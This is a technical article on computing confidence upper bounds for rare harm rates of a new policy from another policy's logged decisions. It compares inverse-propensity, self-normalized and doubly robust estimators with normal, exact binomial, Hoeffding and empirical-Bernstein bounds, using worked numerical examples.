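# Confidence bounds on rare harm rates estimated from another policy's logs

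## Estimating a new policy's harm rate from another policy's logs

Off-policy evaluation uses records of one policy's decisions to estimate how another policy would perform. A policy is a rule that picks an action in a given situation, often with some randomness. The logging policy, h, is the deployed policy that produced the records. The target policy, π, is the new policy that its operators would like to deploy, and they may first want to know how often it would cause harm.

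The most direct way to estimate a target policy's harm rate is to run the policy and count how often requests end in harm. *Optimal and Adaptive Off-policy Evaluation in Contextual Bandits* (Wang, Agarwal and Dudík, 2017) points out that this exposes users to an untested policy and does not scale to a long list of candidates. In some fields the trial itself is dangerous. *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) includes the automatic dosing of propofol, an anaesthetic, among the applications held back by such safety concerns. Live tests are also slow, even where the stakes are only commercial. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (Bottou, Peters and colleagues, 2012) reports that each live experiment on the system that places advertisements on the Bing search engine needed a full implementation of the proposed change and typically took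 a couple of months. The logs already exist, so the practical question becomes the counterfactual one of how often requests would have ended in harm if the target policy had been making the decisions when the logs were recorded.

### What the log holds

The usual model of this setting is the contextual bandit. A context x arrives, such as a patient's history or the text of a search query. The logging policy gives each available action a probability and draws one action, a, from that distribution. An outcome follows, which for a harm rate is a variable Y equal to 1 if the request ended in harm and 0 otherwise. The log keeps the context, the action, the outcome and the propensity, which is the probability the logging policy gave the chosen action in that context. It can't show what a different action would have led to. The name "bandit" comes from the slot machine, whose player likewise learns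 only what the pulled lever pays.

The harm rate θ is the probability that a request handled by the target policy ends in harm. Counting all the harm in the log gives the logging policy's harm rate instead. Counting only the entries where the logged action matches the target policy's choice can also mislead badly if the logging policy favoured that action in easy cases. Bottou and colleagues illustrate this with an old comparison of two kidney stone treatments, with 350 patients each. Removal through a puncture in the skin succeeded in 83% of cases and open surgery in 78%. Yet open surgery did better both among patients with small stones (93% against 87%) and among those with large ones (73% against 69%). Doctors had mostly given the puncture treatment to patients with small stones, who tend to do well with either treatment. A hospital that switched every patient to it should therefore expect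 a success rate below 83%.

Randomization removes this problem. If the action was chosen at random with known probabilities, nothing about the patient beyond the recorded context can have influenced the choice, and an analyst can use the probabilities to correct for the context's influence.

### The weighting identity

The arithmetic uses one number per log entry. The importance weight w is the target policy's probability of the logged action divided by its propensity:

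w = π(a|x) / h(a|x)

An action gets a weight of 9 if the target policy would take it nine times as often as the logging policy did, and a weight of 0 if the target policy would never take it. The idea comes from survey sampling, where Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson published it in 1952.

To see why the weights give the right answer, write D(x) for the probability that context x arrives, and q(x,a) for the probability of harm when action a follows context x. The target policy's harm rate adds up the risk over every context and every action:

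θ = Σₓ D(x) Σₐ π(a|x) q(x,a)

In the log, actions arrive with the logging policy's probabilities instead. The average value of wY over such entries, written E[wY], is therefore

E[wY] = Σₓ D(x) Σₐ h(a|x) · [π(a|x) / h(a|x)] · q(x,a)

The h(a|x) in front cancels the h(a|x) in the denominator, leaving the formula for θ. *Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits* (Waudby-Smith, Wu and colleagues, 2022) does the same cancellation with integrals, which extends it to continuous quantities such as drug doses. The analyst doesn't need to know q or model what causes the harm. This is a large part of the method's appeal for safety work, where nobody may understand the causes yet.

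The same cancellation shows that E[w] = 1 for any two policies, given the assumptions below. If Y = 1 for every entry, then q(x,a) is 1 everywhere, and the formula reduces to the sum of the target policy's probabilities over all actions and contexts, which is 1. The average weight in any one log will differ slightly from 1 by chance, but a large difference suggests that something is wrong with the recorded propensities.

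For example, suppose there is one context and two actions, A and B. The logging policy takes A 90% of the time and B 10% of the time; the target policy does the reverse. A causes harm in 1% of cases and B in 5%. The harm rate in the raw log is then 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 1.4%, while the target policy's true harm rate is 0.1 × 0.01 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 4.6%. Entries with A get a weight of 1/9 and entries with B a weight of 9. The weighted average is 0.9 × 0.01 × 1/9 + 0.1 × 0.05 × 9 = 4.6%, which equals the target policy's true harm rate.

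Bottou and colleagues tested the identity on Bing's live traffic. For five weeks, Bing multiplied the score an advertisement needed for a prominent position by a random factor, on 22 million result pages. The researchers used those logs to estimate how lower thresholds would have changed the number of prominent advertisements, clicks and revenue per page. On a second slice of traffic of the same size, Bing ran thresholds about 18% lower, and the measurements closely matched the estimates. This is good evidence that reweighting works in a live system, but weaker evidence that it works for harm rates, because 22 million pages contain a great many advertisements and clicks, while harm rates are hard to estimate because harmful events are rare.

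### What has to be true

The analyst must know the propensities, ideally because the software that made each random draw recorded its probability at the time. An error in a propensity causes an error in the weight, and therefore in the estimate.

The estimate also requires overlap, meaning that the logging policy had some chance of taking every action the target policy may take. Where h(a|x) is zero and π(a|x) is not, the sum omits the harm from that action. *Cross-Domain Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits* (2026) observes that existing methods therefore cannot evaluate new actions, or actions that a deterministic logging policy never took.

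Overlap can hold even when the logging policy is very unlikely to take some of the new policy's actions. Waudby-Smith and colleagues imagine a trial that gives a novel treatment to most subjects with probability 1/5, but to a small high-risk group with probability 1/1000. A safety analyst would worry most about that group. To evaluate a policy of treating everyone, the analyst would give each treated subject a weight of 1,000 if they are in the high-risk group and 5 otherwise. The maximum weight W is the largest value an importance weight can take, whether or not it appears in the log, so W is 1,000 here even if no high-risk subject was treated.

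The same mix of requests must arrive after the policy changes, and an action in a given context must carry the same risk whichever policy chose it. Bottou and colleagues assumed this when they used Bing data to ask what would have happened if users and advertisers had not reacted to a change. In practice, advertisers do react, by changing their bids. Waudby-Smith and colleagues mention vaccines, another difficult case because one person's vaccination changes other people's risk.

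The derivation also treats each request as one decision with one outcome. When a policy makes a chain of decisions before the outcome arrives, the weights of the separate decisions multiply. Thomas and colleagues show how large the weighted results can get in a simplified version of the mountain-car problem, a standard exercise in which a program drives an underpowered car up a hill. With 20 decisions per run, the largest possible weighted result was about 2.5 billion, but the largest they saw in 100,000 runs was about 316.

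Finally, the simplest bounds require the log entries to be independent draws from one unchanging process.

### Upper bounds and coverage

The average of wY over a log is an estimate of θ, the true harm rate, and for a safety decision the worrying error is an estimate that is too low. An upper bound is a number U, computed from the log, that should exceed θ with probability at least 1 − α, where α is a small error probability the operator chooses in advance, often 5%. The log is random and θ is fixed, so if the logging policy produced many logs of the same size under the same conditions, and α were 5%, at least 95% of the resulting values of U should lie above θ. Coverage is the proportion that actually do, and the nominal level is the stated proportion, 1 − α.

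*Off-policy Confidence Sequences* (Karampatziakis, Mineiro and Ramdas, 2021) uses a strict definition of coverage, under which a method has 95% coverage only if its chance of missing the true value is at most 5% for every possible distribution of contexts and outcomes. The strictness matters because the operator does not know which distribution is the real one. Many popular methods guarantee only that coverage approaches the nominal level as the log grows. *Empirical Likelihood for Contextual Bandits* (Karampatziakis, Langford and Mineiro, 2019) tested one common method, a 95% interval based on the normal distribution, on 2,400 cases built from 40 public datasets. The interval contained the true value in 91.2% of them.

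A narrow interval is not evidence of good coverage. *When Offline Evaluation Misleads* (2026) reports an experiment on click logs from ZOZOTOWN, a large fashion retailer, in which the true click rate under the target policy was 0.00420. A method that predicts outcomes with a fitted model gave a 95% interval from 0.00438 to 0.00474, which missed the true rate. The intervals from importance weighting were about twenty times wider and contained it. If the clicks had been harms, the fitted model's upper bound would still have been above the true rate, so the error would have been harmless. Another model could underestimate the rate instead.

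Safety work can use a one-sided bound because an operator who deploys a policy because the upper bound U is low is no worse off if the true rate is far lower. The whole of α can therefore go to the upper side. If U is at or below a tolerated rate u, the operator has a safety certificate, which is a statement, with a stated error probability, that the policy's harm rate is below u. The tolerated rate and the error probability are easy to confuse. *Coverage Cliffs in Off-Policy Quantile Certification* (Bourigault and Bourigault, 2026) considers an operator who wants evidence that at least 99% of requests stay within a cost budget. The tolerated rate is then 1%, the largest share of future requests that may exceed the budget, and the error probability limits how often the certification procedure gives a wrong answer.

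If U is above u, the result is inconclusive and does not show that the policy is unsafe. A method that always returns U = 1 has perfect coverage but never certifies any policy, so besides coverage, an operator needs a bound low enough to act on.

### Harm rates and mean rewards

Most of the literature bounds a mean reward from below instead of a harm rate from above. Thomas and colleagues, for example, compute a number that the new policy's expected return should exceed. In principle, such a bound can be converted into an upper bound on the harm rate. If the reward r is 1 for a harmless request and 0 for a harmful one, then r = 1 − Y, and subtracting the lower bound on the mean reward from 1 gives an upper bound on the harm rate. Karampatziakis and colleagues used this substitution in their 2019 article to derive the upper end of their interval from the formula for the lower end.

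If the reward measures anything broader than harm, a higher average reward no longer implies a lower harm rate, because benefits to some people can offset damage to others. *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (Jin and Egami, 2026) gives the example of an intervention that helps 60% of a group and hurts the other 40% by the same amount. Its average effect is positive, so a rule that maximizes the average would treat everyone.

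Jin and Egami use the term "harm rate" differently, to mean the share of people whom a treatment leaves worse off than they would have been without it. No log can determine that share exactly, since nobody observes the same person both with and without the treatment. The harm rate θ counts all bad outcomes under the target policy, including those that would have happened anyway, which is why it can be estimated from a log.

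### The example log

A hypothetical log contains 100,000 requests. The target policy always takes one particular action, which the logging policy chose with probability 1% in every context. Each entry with that action has a weight of 1/0.01 = 100, and every other entry has a weight of 0, so W = 100. Bourigault and Bourigault use policies like these in their proofs because the problem is simpler when every weight is either 0 or W. In this example, the logging policy took the action exactly 1,000 times, and none of those requests ended in harm.

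The average weight is 1,000 × 100 / 100,000 = 1, as the theory predicts, and the estimated harm rate is zero. The other 99,000 entries have a weight of 0, so the estimate would still be zero even if 500 of them ended in harm. Only a relevant harm, meaning a harmful entry whose weight is above zero, can change the estimate.

The harm rate equals 1 minus the rate of harmless outcomes, but estimates of the two rates from a finite log need not add up to 1. Chance could easily have produced 970 relevant entries instead of 1,000, about one standard deviation fewer. With no harm among them, the weighted harm average would still be zero, but the weighted average of harmless outcomes would be 0.97. An analyst who subtracted that from 1 would report a harm rate of 3% from a log without a single relevant harm. The two averages add up to the average weight, which, as Bourigault and Bourigault note, need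 not equal 1 in any given log.

Suppose the target policy's true harm rate is 1 in 1,000. If it handled 100,000 requests itself, it would cause about 100 harms. A log of the same size would contain only one relevant harm on average, because the logging policy picks the action in 1% of requests and the action causes harm in 0.1% of those (100,000 × 0.01 × 0.001 = 1). The chance that 1,000 uses of the action produce no harm is 0.999 to the power 1,000, or about 37%. In those cases the log would contain no relevant harms, as in the example, and an operator who treated the estimate of zero as an upper bound would be wrong. One relevant harm would raise the estimate to 0.1%, and a second would double it. At a true rate of 1 in 10,000, the operator would need about ten logs of this size, or a million requests, to expect one relevant harm.

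## Off-policy estimators and why normal intervals fail on rare harm

An estimate of zero from the example log needs a margin of error. The textbook method computes the estimate's standard error from the same log, multiplies it by a constant from the normal distribution, and adds the result to the estimate. Jiang and Li (2016), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, remark that stricter methods are usually too pessimistic and that practitioners use the normal approximation instead. For rare harm, that approximation can fail badly because of how the estimates vary from one log to the next.

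An estimator's bias is the difference between its average estimate over many logs and the true rate. Its variance is the average squared difference between each estimate and that average, and its standard error is the square root of the variance.

### Inverse-propensity weighting

The weighted average of harm from the previous section is the inverse-propensity estimator. For a log of n entries it is

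θ̂_IPS = (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢYᵢ

Its bias is zero if the propensities are correct and overlap holds. Because Y is either 0 or 1, Y² equals Y, and the variance for independent entries is

Var(θ̂_IPS) = (E[w²Y] − θ²) / n

When harm is rare, θ² is negligible and E[w²Y] accounts for almost all of the variance. Owen (2018) shows in *Monte Carlo*, a set of lecture slides, that the average of w²Y over logged requests equals the average of wY over requests that the target policy handles. So E[w²Y] is the harm rate multiplied by the average weight of the target policy's harms. A target policy is fairly easy to evaluate if its harm comes from actions the logging policy often took, and much harder to evaluate if the same amount of harm comes from actions the logging policy avoided. Bourigault and Bourigault find that E[w²Y] also largely determines how many log entries a safety certificate needs.

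In the example, every relevant entry has a weight of 100, so E[w²Y] = 100θ. At a true harm rate of 0.001, the standard error is √(0.1/100,000) = 0.001, as large as the harm rate.

More generally, let m be the expected number of relevant harms in a log. The standard error is about 1/√m of the harm rate if all these harms carry the same weight, and larger if their weights differ. Owen makes the corresponding calculation for ordinary sampling, where a standard error of 10% of the event's rate requires about 100 occurrences of the rare event. With the example's logging policy, it would take 10 million requests to get 100 relevant harms.

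The size of the log matters only through its effect on m. Suppose another company has a log of a million requests, but its logging policy took the relevant action in only 0.1% of them. At a true harm rate of 0.001, the company should also expect one relevant harm, so its log provides no more information about the harm rate than a log a tenth of the size with the same m.

Importance weighting struggles with rare events in logged data, although engineers use it to study rare events in simulations, where they can choose what to sample. Owen gives the example of estimating how often a software project of ten tasks with random durations takes more than 70 days. Lengthening all ten tasks in the simulation worked badly, and one simulated project carried 43% of the total weight. Lengthening only the four tasks on the critical path, where any delay holds up the whole project, gave a probability of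 about 3.2 in 100,000, with a variance about 1,200 times smaller than ordinary simulation would have had. An operator with an existing log can't choose what to sample, because the logging policy has already run. If its designers were careful, it will have avoided the actions that looked dangerous.

### Self-normalization

The average weight in a log is rarely exactly 1. The self-normalized estimator corrects for this by dividing by the total weight instead of by n:

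θ̂_SN = Σᵢ wᵢYᵢ / Σᵢ wᵢ

Kuzborskij, Vernade and colleagues (2020) note in *Confident Off-Policy Evaluation and Selection through Self-Normalized Importance Weighting* that the self-normalized estimate always lies between 0 and 1, whereas the inverse-propensity estimate can exceed 1. In the example, the self-normalized estimate is the proportion of relevant entries that ended in harm.

The division introduces a bias. *Universal Off-Policy Evaluation* (2021) proves this with a log of a single entry. The weight then cancels and leaves only Y, whose average is the harm rate of the logging policy, which may be nothing like that of the target policy. In longer logs the bias shrinks in proportion to 1/n, and a first-order expansion puts it at about

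(θE[w²] − E[w²Y]) / n

The bias is negative when harm is concentrated among heavily weighted entries, so the estimate is then too low on average, which is the dangerous direction. The bias is usually small compared with the standard error in a large log, but Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018) warn in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* that it can be far from negligible in a small or medium-sized one.

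Owen also uses an expansion to obtain the variance of the self-normalized estimator, which is approximately E[w²(Y − θ)²]/n. Self-normalization greatly improves estimates of the rate of harmless outcomes but does almost nothing for estimates of rare harm. In the example's setting, chance variation in the number of relevant entries gives the inverse-propensity estimate of the harmless rate a standard error of about 3 percentage points. Self-normalization removes that source of error and cuts the standard error to 0.1 points. For the harm rate, the standard error is already 0.1 points, and self-normalization lowers the variance by only about 0.1%.

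### What a harm predictor can remove

Another approach, the direct method, fits a model q̂(x,a) that predicts the probability of harm from the context and the action, then averages these predictions over the actions the target policy would take. It needs no weights, so its variance is low, but its bias is the model's average error on those actions. A model of this kind produced the narrow interval that missed the true click rate in the ZOZOTOWN experiment.

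The doubly robust estimator starts from the prediction and uses the logged outcomes to correct it:

θ̂_DR = (1/n) Σᵢ [ q̂(xᵢ,π) + wᵢ(Yᵢ − q̂(xᵢ,aᵢ)) ]

Here q̂(x,π) is the predicted risk in context x, averaged over the target policy's choice of action. The estimator is unbiased if the propensities are correct and the analyst fitted the model on separate data, however bad the predictions are. *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization* (2015) shows that the bias depends on the product of the propensity error and the prediction error, so it disappears if either the propensities or the predictions are right. Suppose the software recorded a propensity of 2% for an action whose true propensity was 1%. The inverse-propensity estimate would on average be half the true harm rate. If the model's predicted risks were all 20% too low, the doubly robust estimate would on average be only 10% too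 low (0.5 × 0.2).

The gain in variance is much less impressive for rare harm. Wang and colleagues split the variance, for correct propensities, into three parts:

n · Var(θ̂_DR) = E[w²q(1 − q)] + Varₓ[q(x,π)] + Eₓ[Varₐ(w(q̂ − q))]

The part with q(1 − q) is outcome noise, the randomness that remains once the context and action are fixed. The part with q(x,π) comes from differences in risk between contexts. Only the last part, which comes from the logging policy's random choice of action, depends on the predictor, and a perfect predictor reduces it to zero. Jiang and Li point out that the variance can therefore stay large even with a perfect predictor if outcomes are noisy.

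The variance of a rare yes-or-no outcome is nearly all noise in this sense. If q is 0.001, then q(1 − q) is 0.000999, so the outcome noise is almost as large as E[w²Y], which was the whole of the original variance. Suppose that all the harm in the example comes from 1% of contexts, in which the target policy's action causes harm 10% of the time, so that the overall harm rate is still 0.001. Even a predictor that gave the correct harm probability in every context would reduce the variance by only about 10%, and the standard error by about 5%.

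A predictor removes most of the variance only if context and action nearly determine the outcome. If the action always caused harm in 0.1% of contexts and never in the others, a perfect predictor would remove about 99% of the variance. But an operator with such a predictor would probably use it to block the harmful requests.

In practice, analysts have to learn the predictor from data that contain few examples of harm. A predictor that put the risk at 5% everywhere, when it was really 0.1%, would more than triple the variance. Clipping, which caps large weights, is another way to lower the variance, but it biases the estimated harm rate downwards.

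In the example log, adding a predictor that assigns the target policy's action the same risk c in every context does not change the estimate. The predictions average c. Each of the 1,000 relevant entries adds a correction of 100 × (0 − c), and these corrections average −c over the 100,000 entries. The estimate is therefore c − c = 0, whether c is one in a million or one in two. If the predicted risks varied with context, the estimate would be slightly above or below zero, but only because of chance differences between the contexts of the relevant entries and the rest.

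A better estimator is unlikely to avoid the problem. Wang and colleagues proved that in the worst case, once the log is large enough, any estimator's mean squared error is at least a constant fraction of the outcome noise divided by n.

### The normal interval

A normal, or Wald, upper bound with 95% nominal coverage is

U = θ̂ + 1.645 × (estimated standard error)

The analyst estimates the standard error from the spread of the values wᵢYᵢ in the log. In the example, a log with k relevant harms gives an estimate of 0.001k and an estimated standard error of almost exactly 0.001√k. The upper bound is therefore 0.001 × (k + 1.645√k), which is about 0.0026 for one relevant harm and about 0.0043 for two. With no relevant harms, the estimate, standard error and upper bound are all zero.

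If the true harm rate is 0.001, a single relevant harm is enough to push the upper bound above it. But about 37% of logs contain no relevant harms and give a bound of zero, so the "95%" bound covers the true rate only about 63% of the time. A 99.9% bound has the same coverage. It raises the multiplier on the standard error from 1.645 to 3.09, but the estimated standard error in those logs is zero.

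The same calculation at other harm rates, still with 100,000 requests and W = 100, gives:

| True harm rate | Relevant harms expected | Chance of none | Coverage of the 95% bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1 | 90% | 10% |
| 0.1% | 1 | 37% | 63% |
| 0.3% | 3 | 5% | 80% |
| 1% | 10 | under 0.01% | 93% |

Coverage improves unevenly as the true rate rises. It is about 93% at 0.26% but drops to 80% at 0.3%, because observing one relevant harm no longer puts the bound above the true rate.

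A miss at a true rate of 0.01% may not matter much, since the policy is quite safe. The serious mistakes happen near the tolerated rate. An operator who tolerates harm in 1 request in 2,000 and relies on this bound would wrongly certify a policy with twice that harm rate in 37% of logs.

The normal interval relies on the central limit theorem, by which averages of many independent values come to follow a normal distribution. The log has 100,000 values, but all except about one are zero. *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization* notes that it can be difficult to know in advance whether a sample is large enough for the theorem to apply. With rare harm, the estimate and its estimated standard error also rise and fall together, so a log that happens to contain too few harms gives an estimate that is too low and a margin that is too small.

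Changing the estimator does not fix the interval. The self-normalized estimate and its standard error are also zero when no relevant entry ended in harm. The doubly robust estimator gives a positive standard error because its predictions add spread. But in the example log, its upper bound would be about 0.00005, one twentieth of the true rate, even if the predicted risk were exactly the true 0.001.

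These failures are far worse than the 91.2% coverage that Karampatziakis and colleagues measured for the normal interval in *Empirical Likelihood for Contextual Bandits*. The 95% margin of error on that measurement ran from 90.0% to 92.3%, so the shortfall was real. But their data came from classification problems, and correct classifications are usually much more common than serious harms. The figure is therefore a poor guide to how the interval behaves when a log is expected to contain only one or two relevant events.

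### Effective sample size

Analysts often check a weighted log by computing its effective sample size. The idea is to ask how many requests the target policy would have to handle itself to give an equally accurate estimate. *Effective sample size approximations as entropy measures* (2026) defines it as a ratio of variances, which in the present notation is

ESS = n · Var(harm rate in n requests handled by the target policy) / Var(θ̂_SN)

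Nobody can compute this exactly without already knowing a good deal about the harm, so analysts use an approximation that needs only the weights:

n_eff = (Σᵢ wᵢ)² / Σᵢ wᵢ²

As *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) explains, n_eff equals n when all the weights are equal and drops towards 1 when a single weight dominates. In the example log, the weights add up to 100,000 and their squares to 10 million, so n_eff is 1,000, which is exactly the number of times the target policy's action appears in the log.

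An effective sample size of 1,000 is large enough for many purposes. If the action caused harm half the time, the standard error would be 1.6 percentage points. But at a harm rate of 0.001, the sample may well contain no harm at all, and the effective sample size would still be 1,000 because its formula doesn't use outcomes.

The astronomy textbook has an example in which the effective sample size does give a useful warning. The target is the part of a normal distribution more than five standard deviations above the mean. Out of 10 million draws from the full distribution, only about 3 land there and get a weight above zero, so the effective sample size is tiny. It reflects the rarity in this example because the rarity affects the weights, but the rarity of harm may appear only in the outcomes.

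Elvira and colleagues traced how the outcomes drop out of the formula for effective sample size, n_eff. By definition, effective sample size depends on the quantity being estimated, so the same weighted sample can work well for one quantity and very badly for another. The usual derivation of the formula, which goes back to a 1992 report by Augustine Kong, makes two successive approximations and discards a remainder. That remainder contains the link between large weights and unusual outcomes, which a safety analyst needs to know about. *Effective Sample Size for Importance Sampling based on discrepancy measures* (2016) makes the same criticism of the formula. Elvira and colleagues add that n_eff can never fall below 1, even for an estimator whose variance is infinite.

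Waudby-Smith and colleagues imagined a trial that shows how misleading the number can be. In it, a treated subject has a weight of 1,000 in the high-risk group and 5 otherwise. Suppose there are 100,000 subjects, 1% of them high-risk, and the treatment harms 10% of high-risk subjects and 0.1% of the others. The true harm rate is then about 0.2%, and slightly more than half of the harm falls on the high-risk group.

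On average, the log contains one treated high-risk subject. If it contains one, n_eff is about 6,700. If it contains none, the log has no information about the people most at risk, yet n_eff rises to about 19,800 because the only very large weight is gone. Computed with the true risks, the ratio in the definition gives an effective sample size for the harm rate of only about 200.

The normal bound fails here too, even though the log should contain about 20 relevant harms, because nearly all of them come from ordinary subjects. In roughly nine logs out of ten, no treated high-risk subject is harmed. The estimate is then near 0.1%, and the 95% upper bound is typically about 0.14%, well below the true 0.2%. The bound's actual coverage is around 11%. A count of relevant harms is therefore reassuring only if their weights are representative of the target policy's harms.

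### Correcting the interval

Jeunen, Mandav and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Objective Recommendation via Multivariate Policy Learning*, propose using the effective sample size to widen the normal interval. They replace n in the variance and interval formulas with

ñ = 1 + n(ESS − 1)/ESS

The interval is nearly the same as the ordinary normal interval when the effective sample size is large, because ñ is then close to n. When the effective sample size is close to 1, ñ is far below n, which makes the interval much wider.

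They tried several estimates of the effective sample size. Some use only the weights, while others multiply each entry's weight by the size of its reward, so entries with no reward don't count. The estimate that worked best divides the total of these products by the largest one. If the largest product is half of the total, for example, the effective sample size is 2.

The researchers tested the intervals on simulated data with five target policies and logs of 8 to about a million entries, repeating each simulation 2,000 times. Normal intervals had poor coverage in logs of up to about 10,000 entries. All the corrected intervals had better coverage in small logs, did not exceed 95% coverage by much, and approached the normal interval as the logs grew. Averaged over the target policies, the best corrected interval needed about one sixtieth as much data as the normal interval to reach its nominal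 coverage.

That is a large improvement for their problem, which was to predict rewards such as the number of days a person uses an app. The average reward in the simulation was about 0.05, or 50 times the harm rate of 0.001 used here, and the reward was a count that could exceed 1. We need the formula to work out what happens when a log contains one relevant event or none, because the results don't show this.

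With the example log's weight-based effective sample size of 1,000, ñ is 99,901 instead of 100,000. This correction is negligible, and it multiplies a standard error of zero anyway. With the reward-based versions, the effective sample size after one relevant harm is 1, and the interval becomes infinitely wide. After no relevant harms, the formula divides zero by zero and gives no answer. An operator could treat that case as inconclusive to avoid a false certificate, but this would ignore 1,000 uses of an action without harm, which are evidence that the action is not very dangerous.

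## Upper bounds guaranteed at every sample size

The example log contains 1,000 uses of the target policy's action, all harmless, which limits how dangerous that action can be. If it caused harm 1% of the time, the chance of seeing no harm in 1,000 uses would be about 1 in 23,000. Several methods use this kind of reasoning to compute an upper bound with at least 95% coverage in a log of any size, without relying on the normal approximation. On the example log, their bounds range from 0.3% to 39%.

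### Exact binomial bounds

In the example, the logging policy took the relevant action with the same probability in every context, so the relevant entries are a random sample of the requests that the target policy would handle. Bourigault and Bourigault prove, for a model with one context, that given N relevant entries, the number of harms among them follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in N tosses of a biased coin.

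Charles Clopper and Egon Pearson published the standard bound for such counts in 1934. If k of the N entries ended in harm, their 95% upper bound is the harm rate at which k or fewer harms would occur exactly 5% of the time. At any higher rate, such a low count would be even less likely. When k is zero, the bound U solves

(1 − U)^N = α, so U = 1 − α^(1/N) ≈ ln(1/α) / N

For α = 5%, ln(1/α) is 2.996, so after N trials without harm, the 95% upper bound is about 3/N. This is known as the "rule of three". For the example log, the bound is 0.0030.

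An action logged with probability 1/W appears about n/W times in n requests, so the bound is about 3 divided by that count, or 3W/n. The analyst can also get this bound without counting those appearances. Each of the n requests has a θ/W chance of being logged with both that action and a harm, so the bound on θ/W is 3/n, and multiplying by W gives 3W/n.

When the log contains no relevant harm, the upper bound can be lowered only slightly without losing the guarantee. Suppose a method returned 0.002 for every such log. If the true harm rate were 0.0025, about 8% of logs would contain no relevant harm, so the bound would be too low more often than the promised 5%.

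The exact bound also fixes the coverage failures of the normal bound. At a true harm rate of 0.3%, it covers the true rate in 95% of logs, compared with only 80% for the normal bound. At 0.1%, it always covers the true rate, because even a log without relevant harm gives a bound of 0.3%. A stricter error probability now also makes a difference, raising the bound for the example log to 0.0069 at 99.9% confidence.

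Bootstrapping, a popular alternative, has the same problem as the normal bound. The analyst draws many new logs from the original one, with replacement, and takes the bound from the spread of the resulting estimates. If the original log contains no relevant harm, neither does any log drawn from it, so the bootstrap upper bound is zero. Hanna, Stone and Niekum (2016), in *Bootstrapping with Models*, call bootstrap intervals "semi-safe" because they need much less data than guaranteed bounds but have no guarantee in a finite log.

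### Unequal weights and random rounding

When the weights vary, the harms no longer count equally and the binomial distribution doesn't apply directly. The analyst can make it apply again by random rounding, which means drawing a variable B for each entry that equals 1 with probability wY/W and 0 otherwise. A harm with the maximum weight W always counts, a harm with half that weight counts half the time, and a harmless entry never counts. The mean of B is θ/W, so the analyst can apply the Clopper–Pearson method to the total count in n trials and multiply the result by W, and the guarantee is still exact.

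Rounding increases the variance. The variance of wY is E[w²Y] − θ², while the variance of WB is Wθ − θ², as if every harm had the maximum weight. In the previous section's trial, with weights of 1,000 for treated high-risk subjects and 5 for other treated subjects, rounding roughly doubles the variance. About 82% of logs have a rounded count of zero, which gives an upper bound of 3.0%. That is 15 times the true rate of 0.2%, but the normal bound was usually below the true rate.

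The bound also depends partly on chance, because the rounding is random. Suppose the log contains 20 harmed subjects, all with a weight of 5, and the rounding counts each one with probability 0.5%. About nine in ten analysts would then report a bound of 0.030, and nearly all the rest would report 0.047. An analyst who reran the rounding until the bound looked good would lose the guarantee. The operator can prevent this by fixing the random seed before anyone looks at the outcomes.

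### Hoeffding and empirical-Bernstein bounds

Concentration inequalities limit how far an average is likely to fall from its true mean. They can handle unequal weights without rounding. The best known is Hoeffding's inequality, which for values between 0 and W gives the upper bound

U = θ̂ + W √( ln(1/α) / (2n) )

Here θ̂ is the inverse-propensity estimate. The margin doesn't depend on the outcomes. For the example log, it is 100 × √(2.996/200,000), or 0.39, about 130 times the exact bound.

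Hoeffding's inequality has to hold for every distribution on the range from 0 to W, including one that equals 0 half the time and W the other half, which has a standard deviation of 50. At a true harm rate of 0.001, the actual standard deviation of wY is about 0.3, but the formula doesn't use this. To get an upper bound of 0.003 from it, an operator would need about 1.7 billion requests without a relevant harm.

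Empirical-Bernstein bounds do use the observed variance. Bourigault and Bourigault use a version that Andreas Maurer and Massimiliano Pontil published in 2009:

U = θ̂ + √( 2σ̂² ln(2/α) / n ) + 7W ln(2/α) / (3(n − 1))

where σ̂² is the sample variance of the values wY. W now appears only in the last term, where the divisor is n − 1 instead of √n. In the example log, the estimate and the sample variance are both zero, and the last term gives an upper bound of 0.0086.

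That last term keeps the bound from collapsing to zero like the normal bound when the sample variance is zero, which may only mean that the log contains none of the rare harms. The resulting bound is still 2.9 times the exact bound. Part of the gap comes from the constant 7/3, which covers the error in estimating the variance. The rest comes from using ln(2/α) instead of ln(1/α), because the inequality has to control errors in both the mean and the variance.

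These are the 95% upper bounds for a log like the example but with different numbers of relevant harms:

| Relevant harms | Normal | Exact binomial | Empirical Bernstein | Hoeffding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.0030 | 0.0086 | 0.39 |
| 1 | 0.0026 | 0.0047 | 0.012 | 0.39 |
| 5 | 0.0087 | 0.010 | 0.020 | 0.39 |
| 10 | 0.015 | 0.017 | 0.027 | 0.40 |

An analyst could also discard the 99,000 irrelevant entries and apply the formulas to the other 1,000, each with a weight of 1. Hoeffding's bound would improve tenfold to 0.039, although this adds no information. The empirical-Bernstein bound would stay at 0.0086, because W/n equals 1/N in this example.

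Replacing W with the largest weight in the log can make the upper bound too low. In the trial, about 37% of logs contain no treated high-risk subject, so their largest observed weight is 5 instead of 1,000. An empirical-Bernstein bound computed with 5 falls below the true harm rate in about half of those logs, so the nominal 95% bound would be too low in about 18% of all logs. With the correct W, the bound is typically about 0.088, and almost all of it comes from the last term.

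### Bounding harm through safe outcomes

When W is unknown or so large that these bounds are useless, the analyst can find a lower bound on the rate of safe outcomes, using w(1 − Y) instead of wY, and subtract it from 1. Waudby-Smith and colleagues call this the "mirroring trick" and credit Thomas and colleagues with its first use in off-policy evaluation.

An upper bound on the harm rate and a lower bound on the safe rate treat missing data in opposite ways, even though every outcome is either harmful or safe. The upper bound has to allow for rare, heavily weighted harms that the log happened to miss, and without a known W there is no limit to how much they could add. The lower bound can ignore heavily weighted safe outcomes that the log missed, because they could only make the true safe rate higher.

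Suppose that 1% of the target policy's requests come from a group for which the logging policy almost never took the relevant action, and that the action always harms this group. Most logs will contain no instance of the action in this group, so the weighted average of harm will leave out the harm to it. The missing entries also lower the average weight to about 0.99, so the weighted average of safe outcomes cannot be much above 0.99, apart from chance variation. Subtracting that average from 1 therefore counts the missing 1% as harm.

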